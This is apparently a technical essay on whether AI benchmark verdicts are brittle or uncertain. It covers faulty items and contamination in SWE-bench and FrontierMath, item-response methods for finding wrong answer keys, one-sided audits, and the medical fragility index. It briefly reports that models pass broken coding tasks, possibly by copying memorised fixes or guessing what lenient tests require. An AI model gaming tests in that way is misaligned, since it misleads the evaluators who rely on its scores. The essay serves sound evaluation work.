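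When Parupudi pooled the questions from all the pairs, the figure rose to 99.7%, so the stable questions did contribute less than their share. But this may be a result of how the study selects them. Two models differ on a stable question only if one is right in all 26 settings and the other is wrong in all 26. Even if one model is always right, the other is very unlikely to be wrong every time by guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being wrong all 26 times (0.75²⁶). A model that always picks the first option will be right at least once on every question, because the six orders put each option first at least once.

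If model A knew the answers to 300 questions on which model B could only guess, nearly all 300 would be excluded as unstable. The models could then appear tied on the remaining questions even though A knew much more. Parupudi acknowledges that using fewer settings would leave more stable questions and might separate some of the pairs. The paper explicitly does not claim that the models are equally capable, but its conclusion that "the order is not in the data" goes too far.

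The changes in first place don't depend on this selection, but some of them may reflect unreadable answers rather than wrong ones. Models could write at most eight tokens (short pieces of text), and the software marked an answer wrong if it found no letter or digit. It also converted the text to capitals before searching for a letter from A to D, so it could mistake the word "a" for the answer A. In the likelihood settings, the prompt leaves out the options, which makes questions that begin "Which of the following" hard to answer. Parupudi published a count of unreadable answers for each question but left the analysis of their effect for future work.

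In the published scores, the ranking appears steadier when every model gets a suitable format. If each model is judged by its best setting, gemma4-31b leads by 4.6 percentage points, and only 3 of the 66 model pairs change order from the reference ranking. The best setting is usually the relevant one for judging what a model can do. Someone choosing a model for a product should use the setting in which the product will run.

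The results also matter for shortened benchmarks, which often keep the most discriminating items. Parupudi found that the 100 most discriminating questions were unstable for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all questions. Before trusting a conclusion from such a benchmark, an analyst should rerun the items that decide it in a few other settings and read the answers the software could not interpret.

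### Exposure and relevance

OpenAI tested whether models had seen SWE-bench Verified's solutions during training by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. In one case, Gemini gave details of both the fix and the task after receiving only the problem's ID.

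These examples prove exposure to particular problems but don't show how much it raised the scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible because the tests were faulty. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 problems. If exposure explains even some of those 31 successes, it could account for a considerable part of recent progress.

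If an exposed item is removed only for the models known to have seen it, the models are no longer compared on the same test. Removing it for every model keeps the comparison fair, but also discards correct answers that did not depend on memorization. Replacing it with a new item of the same kind is better, if the benchmark's makers can write one.

Whether an item is relevant depends on the conclusion being drawn. METR's five RE-Bench tasks, for example, reward repeated improvement of a measurable result, so they are suitable for judging whether a model can do this kind of research but less suitable as a large part of a general measure of ability. An analyst who thinks they count for too much in a general measure could reduce their weight, but has no reason to mark the successes as failures.

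### How common faulty items are

Three large audits in 2026 found many faulty items in benchmarks widely used by developers. The audits used different methods to select items for review, so their percentages of faulty items are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | How auditors chose the items | Items reviewed | Faulty items | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 138 of 500 | 82 | at least 16% |
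| SWE-bench Pro | an automated filter flagged them | 286 of 731 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | an AI-assisted review covered the benchmark, followed by human review | 350 | about 147 | 42% |

At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model often fails are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, and the 362 problems the engineers didn't review may contain more.

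Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks uses 45 problems from the same benchmark. Two tests that rejected correct solutions would have been enough to keep Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 below the checkpoint's threshold.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. A filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates may be compatible, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient.

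Models can pass broken tasks. The highest score OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them, because only 531 tasks are not broken. If the engineers' count of broken tasks is right, it passed at least 105. It may have benefited from lenient tests, copied the fix, or guessed what the tests required. An audit of only the model's failures would miss the broken tasks it passed.

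OpenAI has not published a corrected ranking for either coding benchmark, so its audits don't show whether any model's rank would change. The audits did lead OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and later to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Epoch AI published new scores for FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised benchmark, released in June and described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the original problems and removed 12 problems. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), all scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly the same.

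Even a large number of faulty items may therefore have little effect on a ranking if they lower every model's score by a similar amount. They matter more when a conclusion depends on the score itself. For example, if a developer had set a threshold on the original FrontierMath, the errors could have kept a model below it.

### Finding suspect items from response patterns

Expert review is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to use models' answers to identify the most suspicious items. If an item's answer key is wrong, stronger models tend to score lower on it than weaker ones, because they more often give the correct answer, which is then marked wrong.

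Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to examine 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test science and mathematics, and four test whether a model can recognise the better of several responses. With answers from 114 models, they fitted a curve to each item in which the probability of success is

p(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

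As in the simpler versions of item response theory, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The new quantities are c, the success rate of a very weak model, and d, the success rate of a very strong one. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the models' abilities, using only items on which stronger models tend to do better.
2. For each item, fit a curve with d set to 1, so that success rises towards certainty.
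3. Fit another with d set to 0, so that success falls towards zero.
4. Rank the items by how much better the falling curve fits the models' results.

Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys, not counting items with no single best answer. The falling curve fitted better for 874 items in all. Of these, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items.

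Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which keys were wrong after it read arguments from other strong models, so experts have not confirmed these error rates. If strong models share a misconception, both the method and the check will count the correct key as an error. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that many models share.

The method can flag items whose answer keys are correct. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA-Diamond's keys were correct because experts had written and checked the questions, but the method still flagged 6 of 165. On a well-designed difficult question, weak models may guess at random while stronger ones agree on a plausible wrong answer. A flag is therefore a reason to review an item's key, but not enough to change it.

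Analysts with fewer resources can count how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key. This simple method was right about 91.5% of the 200 items it ranked most suspicious. The number of models matters more than the choice of method. For the top 100 items, the precision of Land and Bikel's method fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

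Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used only six models at a time but collected 20 answers from each model to every item. Their method, BSDProbe, flags an item if stronger models succeed on it less often than weaker ones, by more than chance would readily explain. The flags depended heavily on the choice of models. On GSM8K, the method flagged 4% of items with one group of six models and 28% with another. On GPQA, it flagged between 48% and 58%. Reviewing flagged items uncovered faults, including duplicate options and wrong answer keys. But experts had checked GPQA's questions, so such high rates suggest that many of the flags reflect differences between the models rather than faults in the questions.

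Response patterns are especially useful when a verdict depends on plain accuracy because, unlike the flip count, they suggest which items to check first.

The patterns can also help detect exposure to a benchmark's answers. On benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise the better response, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have learned these benchmarks' answers, including the wrong ones, although it could also have been trained on data with the same biases.

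These methods are better at finding errors that count against strong models than errors that help them. If the key is wrong and the strongest models make the same mistake, they are marked correct, the item appears sound, and the methods miss the error. Land and Bikel also left 1,685 items out of the curve fitting because all the text-generating models gave the same answer to them. For most of these items, that answer matched the key. When all the models disagree with the key, this suggests that the key may be wrong, so Land and Bikel analysed those items separately.

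### Auditing both sides

An audit that looks for errors in only one direction can reverse a verdict. Suppose a model needs 150 right answers out of 200 to reach a threshold and has 146. Six of its 54 failures and six of its 146 successes are marking errors. An auditor who checks only the failures will raise the score to 152 and conclude that the model has reached the threshold. Checking only the successes would lower the score to 140. A full audit would leave it at 146 and the verdict unchanged.

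This bias can arise without dishonesty, because people look harder at results that surprise or disappoint them. A company that wants to top a leaderboard has reason to examine its model's failures, while one that hopes to stay below a danger threshold has reason to examine the model's successes. Auditing only items that a strong model fails, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, mostly reveals tests that are too strict. Even a search for pivotal items can cause this bias, because it lists only items whose change would reverse the verdict.

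For each suspect item that counts against the current verdict, auditors should also review one that supports it and is similar in subject, format and difficulty. They should mix the two groups and remove the models' answers and marks, so that reviewers do not know whether an item supports the verdict. Ideally, reviewers work out each answer from the source before they see the existing answer key.

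Auditors have to scale the results to the size of each group. In the example, suppose reviewers check 27 of the 54 failures and find three errors, then check 27 of the 146 successes and find one. Three of the four errors found counted against the model, but if the samples are representative, the estimated totals are 6 errors among the failures and 5.4 among the successes, which nearly cancel out. When auditors match items by difficulty, they should do this calculation separately for each level. With so few errors found, the estimates are very uncertain, and a verdict this close to its threshold would justify checking all 200 items.

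Reviewers should also receive some items that nobody considers suspicious. OpenAI's engineers formed their own judgement of each SWE-bench Pro task before they saw the automated analysis, which reduced its influence on them. But the filter had flagged every task they reviewed, so the audit cannot show how often they would call an unflagged task broken.

Transcripts often reveal whether the model succeeded, so it is harder to keep auditors who read them from knowing which conclusion an item supports. One group can check the questions and answer keys without seeing any model's answers, and another can then read the transcripts. The auditors should also decide in advance how many items to review. If they stop once they find enough errors to reverse the verdict, they may miss errors that would have restored it.

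## Telling a brittle verdict from an uncertain one

A verdict is uncertain if it may not hold on a fresh sample of similar items, even after auditors have repaired the faulty items in the test. It is brittle if a small, plausible change to the existing items would reverse it. A confidence interval measures uncertainty, and flip and deletion counts help detect brittleness. Evaluators need both, because a lead that would almost certainly reappear on fresh items can still depend on a small share of the items in the test.

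### The same lead on 100 items and on 10,000

Model A leads model B in each of these invented comparisons.

| Items | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | A's lead | Lead in standard errors | Deletions that put B ahead | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 700 | 2 points | 5.0 | 201 | 2.01% |
| 100 | 9 | 7 | 2 points | 0.5 | 3 | 3% |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 20 points | 1.5 | 5 | 25% |
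| 10,000 | 2,000 | 700 | 13 points | 26 | 1,301 | 13% |

If A alone solves a items out of N and B alone solves b, the standard error of the lead is √(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N. That is 0.4 percentage points in the first row and 4 points in the second. If A's true lead were 2 points, B would tie or beat A about once in three million tries on a fresh set of 10,000 items, and about 35% of the time on a fresh set of 100.

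Yet the share of items an analyst has to delete is almost the same. With 100 times as many items, A's lead also grows 100-fold, from 2 items to 200, so erasing it still takes deleting 2% of the test. The shares in the table differ only because B needs one more deletion to get past a tie. The standard error shrinks because chance differences between items tend to cancel out in a larger sample, but an analyst who deletes only items that favour A prevents this cancelling.

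The third row shows the opposite combination. A's lead on 20 items is not statistically significant, but reversing it would require removing a quarter of them.

Broderick and colleagues found a real case like the first row. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and researchers later surveyed about 23,000 of those who had signed up. The researchers estimated that Medicaid raised the share of people who did not rate their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points, which is 5.5 standard errors. Removing 155 people (0.66%) made the estimate slightly negative, and removing 219 (0.94%) made it negative and statistically significant.

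### Signal, noise and shape

To explain such results, Broderick and colleagues compare the noise and shape of the influence scores with a third quantity, the signal, which is the size of the change that would reverse the verdict. When two models take the same items, the noise is the standard deviation of the differences between their marks. The influence scores predict that removing a given fraction of the data can reverse the verdict if

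signal / noise ≤ shape.

In the first two rows of the table, the signal is 2 points and the noise is 40, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05. The lead in standard errors is √N times this ratio, which gives 5 for 10,000 items and 0.5 for 100. The condition for a reversal doesn't contain N, so the share of items that must be deleted to reverse the lead is almost the same in both rows.

A result can reverse without outliers. In the first row, all 900 items that only A solved have the same influence, and deleting any 201 of them puts B ahead. For a given amount of noise, outliers lower the shape. When an analyst removes 1% of the data, the shape is about 0.027 if the influence scores follow a normal distribution, but only 0.002 if they follow a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. The shape reaches its maximum of about 0.1 when all the removed points have equal influence.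 Outliers still make results more sensitive because they increase the noise, which also widens the confidence interval.

Broderick and colleagues confirmed this with simulated regressions on 5,000 points that contained no outliers or modelling errors. In the noisiest regressions, the influence scores predicted that removing less than 1% of the points would reverse the slope. They also reanalysed a study of cash payments to poor households in Mexican villages. The original study had trimmed extreme values from the data on the villages' better-off households, but the results for those households were still much more sensitive than the results for the poor households.

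As a test grows, a verdict of "no significant difference" can be overturned by deleting a smaller share of its items. Suppose two models take a 100-item test, and each solves 8 items that the other misses. Deleting 7 items, or 7% of the test, can give one model a significant lead. If the test has 10,000 items and each model solves 800 that the other misses, deleting 77 items, or 0.77%, is enough. This weakness matters when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than the last because tests found no significant difference. A claim that the difference is smaller than a stated margin avoids the weakness, because the margin does not shrink as the number of items grows.

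### Random removal

Worst-case removal shows how far deleting a carefully chosen subset can move a result, but random deletion would rarely pick such a subset. Deleting 201 random items from the first comparison would typically remove about 18 that only A solved and 14 that only B solved, cutting A's lead from 200 items to 196. In the second comparison, deleting three random items would put B ahead about once in 1,900 tries.

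Random removal therefore makes both leads look safe, although the second is only half a standard error. The test is too mild to measure uncertainty. Removing a random fraction α of the items typically moves an average by √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, which is a tenth of a standard error for 1% of the items and a full standard error for half of them. To measure uncertainty this way, an analyst should repeatedly remove a random half of the items.

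This formula helps interpret the two-vote reversal on Chatbot Arena. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed 1% of votes at random, the leader changed in 23% of trials. When they removed 0.1%, it changed in 3%. If the formula holds approximately for a fitted ranking, both figures imply a lead of only 0.06 to 0.07 standard errors. A fresh sample of votes would then put the second model ahead nearly half the time. The two models were practically tied, so the verdict was uncertain as well as brittle.

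The leader on each of the other data sets never changed in these trials, but by the same formula this rules out only leads smaller than about 0.2 standard errors. It doesn't show that those rankings would hold on fresh data.

Huang, Shen and colleagues argue for testing worst-case removal even when a lead is many standard errors wide, because confidence intervals usually assume that the data points are independent draws from the population of interest. That assumption may not hold on Chatbot Arena, where the same visitor may vote several times and visitors choose their own prompts. Benchmark items can share an author, a source or a grading program, so a fault that affects a whole group of items can distort the result more than random errors would.

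If one item in five is faulty, roughly the rate that audits found in some coding benchmarks, and the faults fall at random, deleting all the faulty items would put B ahead about 9% of the time in the 100-item comparison and practically never in the first 10,000-item comparison. B would overtake A in the larger comparison only if the faults were concentrated in items that only A solved. An analyst should therefore check whether those items have something in common.

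### The fragility index in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for years about how useful such counts are. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed the current form of the fragility index in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. The index applies to trials with a statistically significant result, meaning a P-value below 0.05. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

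To calculate the index, researchers take the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, and change one patient at a time from "no event" to "event". After each change they recalculate the P-value with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts. The index is the number of changes needed to bring the P-value to 0.05 or more.

Walsh and colleagues calculated the fragility index for 399 trials from five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. The index was zero in 40 trials because their results were no longer significant once Fisher's test replaced the original analysis.

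One trial with a low index tested magnesium injections in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks. It reported 24% fewer deaths, with a P-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

Walsh and colleagues also compared the index with the number of patients whose outcomes were unknown because they had dropped out. That number was larger than the index in 162 of the 306 trials that clearly reported it. Evaluators of AI models can similarly compare the flip count with the number of marks in doubt, such as those that depend on disputed answer keys or on replies the grader could not read. A flip count of 5 is reassuring if only 2 marks are in doubt, but not if 30 are.

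An invented example from the same paper shows why reports should give both a count and a share. In one trial, 1 of 100 treated patients and 9 of 100 others have heart attacks. In another, 200 of 4,000 treated patients and 250 of 4,000 others do. Both P-values are about 0.02. The first result has an index of 1 and the second an index of about 9, so the second looks sturdier by count. But it looks more fragile by share, because 9 patients are about 0.1% of the second trial, while 1 patient is 0.5% of the first.

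### Does the count only restate the P-value?

Critics object that the fragility index adds little to the P-value. *Fragility Index* (Yang and Berdine, 2019) cites a 2017 article by Carter, McKie and Storlie, "The Fragility Index: a P-value in sheep's clothing?" According to *Reply* (2018), a letter about the use of the index, Carter and colleagues simulated 60,000 trials with 100 to 1,000 patients per group and found that a higher index, like a lower P-value, did not indicate a stronger effect.

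Data from real trials support the critics. In the sample collected by Walsh and colleagues, the median index was 3 for P-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 for those below 0.001. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* also reports a strong inverse correlation between the index and the P-value, and attributes it to the way the index is derived from the P-value. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) points out that requiring a minimum index amounts to using a stricter significance test.

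This objection also holds for benchmarks scored by plain accuracy. When two models are compared on the same items, the deletion share is the lead plus one item, so "2.01% of the items" adds almost nothing to "a lead of 2 points". When a score is compared with a fixed threshold, the flip count and the confidence interval both follow from the total score and the number of items. A report that gives only the count is restating a familiar number in units that may be easier to understand, without adding evidence.

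Item analysis adds information when it identifies particular items. In a fitted ranking, a few votes can have far more influence than the rest, and a P-value doesn't show which ones. Under plain accuracy, the 900 items that only A solved have equal influence, but an analyst with item-level results can see whether 250 of them come from one subject or use the same grading program. Evaluators can also check the answer key for an item they find or run a model on it again, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again to see whether the outcome would have been different.

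Another objection is that the index depends on an arbitrary line between significant and non-significant results. Gelman (2017), in *Fragility index is too fragile*, published a correspondent's argument that researchers should abandon this line instead of finding better ways to use it. Gelman agreed, calling the index clever but "built on a foundation of sand". The criticism applies equally to a leaderboard that makes a tiny lead look important. It is weaker when crossing a safety threshold triggers specific precautions, because even if the threshold is arbitrary, people affected by the decision have reason to know how close the result was.

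Alexander and colleagues also warn that the patients who determine the index may be unusual. In their example, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 untreated patients have an event, and the difference is not significant. Changing seven outcomes would make it significant, but all seven must be among the 15 untreated patients with events, who are only 1.9% of the participants.

Their alternative, the stochastic fragility index, is the smallest number k for which more than a chosen share (one half by default) of all possible groups of k patients could reverse the result. Within each group, the analyst can still change only the outcomes that best help reverse the result.

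The same idea works for deleting items. In the 10,000-item comparison with a 2-point lead, a random group has to contain about 2,230 items (22%) before it is more likely than not to include 201 that only A solved. In the 100-item comparison, the group needs 29 items (29%). The worst-case figures are 2% and 3%. A suspected fault that affects a random 5% of the items is therefore unlikely to reverse either lead.

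### Limits of removing items

A search through enough subsets will find a reversal even when nothing is wrong with the items. An analyst who tries 20 ways of grouping them, each with an independent 5% chance of producing a misleading reversal, will find at least one 64% of the time. Even when the analyst tries only one grouping, clean simulated data can reverse after a few deletions, so a small deletion count is not evidence of a fault. Analysts should choose the groupings before they see the results and report every grouping they tried. They can also run the same search on results simulated from the fitted model. If reversals take about as few deletions in the simulations, the count is no reason to suspect the items.

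Removing items also can't show what a benchmark has left out. A test of medical knowledge without any questions about children could pass every check described here without measuring how a model would advise a parent. An analyst can only calculate how large a difference on the missing items would reverse the result. Suppose the 10,000-item test lacks a subject that deserves 1,000 items. A leads by 200 items, so B would need a lead of more than 20 percentage points on that subject to move ahead. Judging whether such a gap is plausible requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

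### What to report

Six pieces of information would let readers judge how much a verdict depends on individual items:

1. **The decision rule.** State the threshold, scoring method and treatment of unreadable answers, and say when the evaluators fixed them. List the groupings they planned to test.
2. **The counts.** Give the flip count and the deletion count, each with its share of the items, beside the confidence interval.
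3. **The deciding items or splits.** Name them. If publication would spoil the test, give the list to an independent reviewer and publish only the subjects and the number of items in each.
4. **A random-removal comparison.** Remove the same number of items at random to see how much the worst case depends on careful selection. Then remove random halves of the test to see how uncertain the verdict is.
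5. **The inspection result.** Say how many items reviewers checked on each side of the verdict, what faults they found and how many marks are still in doubt.
6. **A plain judgement.** Say whether the verdict is sound, uncertain, brittle, or both uncertain and brittle, and why.

The judgement should lead to a particular response.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The confidence interval includes the threshold, or zero in a comparison, and the items are sound | add items, especially near the threshold |
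| Enough marks are wrong or in doubt to reverse the verdict | repair the items and calculate the verdict again |
| The items are sound, but the verdict depends on one split | make a weaker claim that names the split |
| The interval is clear, and no plausible fault or change of mix would reverse the verdict | keep the verdict |

For a score based on a fitted ability, the most useful new items are those that a model at the threshold would solve about half the time. In the simplest version of item response theory, such an item provides about five times as much information as one the model would solve 95% of the time. In the 100-item comparison, a lead that stayed at 2 points would need about 1,500 items to be statistically significant.

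More items of the same kind will not help if the problem is a low signal-to-noise ratio. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that arenas collect voters' confidence as well as their choices, filter out prompts that barely separate the models, and improve the quality of judgements. If the ratio is still low, Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep the result but treat it as less applicable to populations that differ from the sample. For a benchmark, this could mean replacing "A is better at science" with "A is better on this test, mainly because of its chemistry results".

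The verdict on AusClinBench, the Australian medical benchmark, is uncertain, and it is also brittle if the answer keys contain more errors. Changing two of the leading model's marks from right to wrong (1.5% of the items) could turn the undecided verdict into "models fail", while deleting items would take 27 (20%) to do the same. It hardly matters which two marks are picked, because the leading model has so many right answers that two chosen at random would both be right 86% of the time. Independent reviewers should therefore check the existing keys before the author writes the roughly 200 extra questions needed to narrow the interval.
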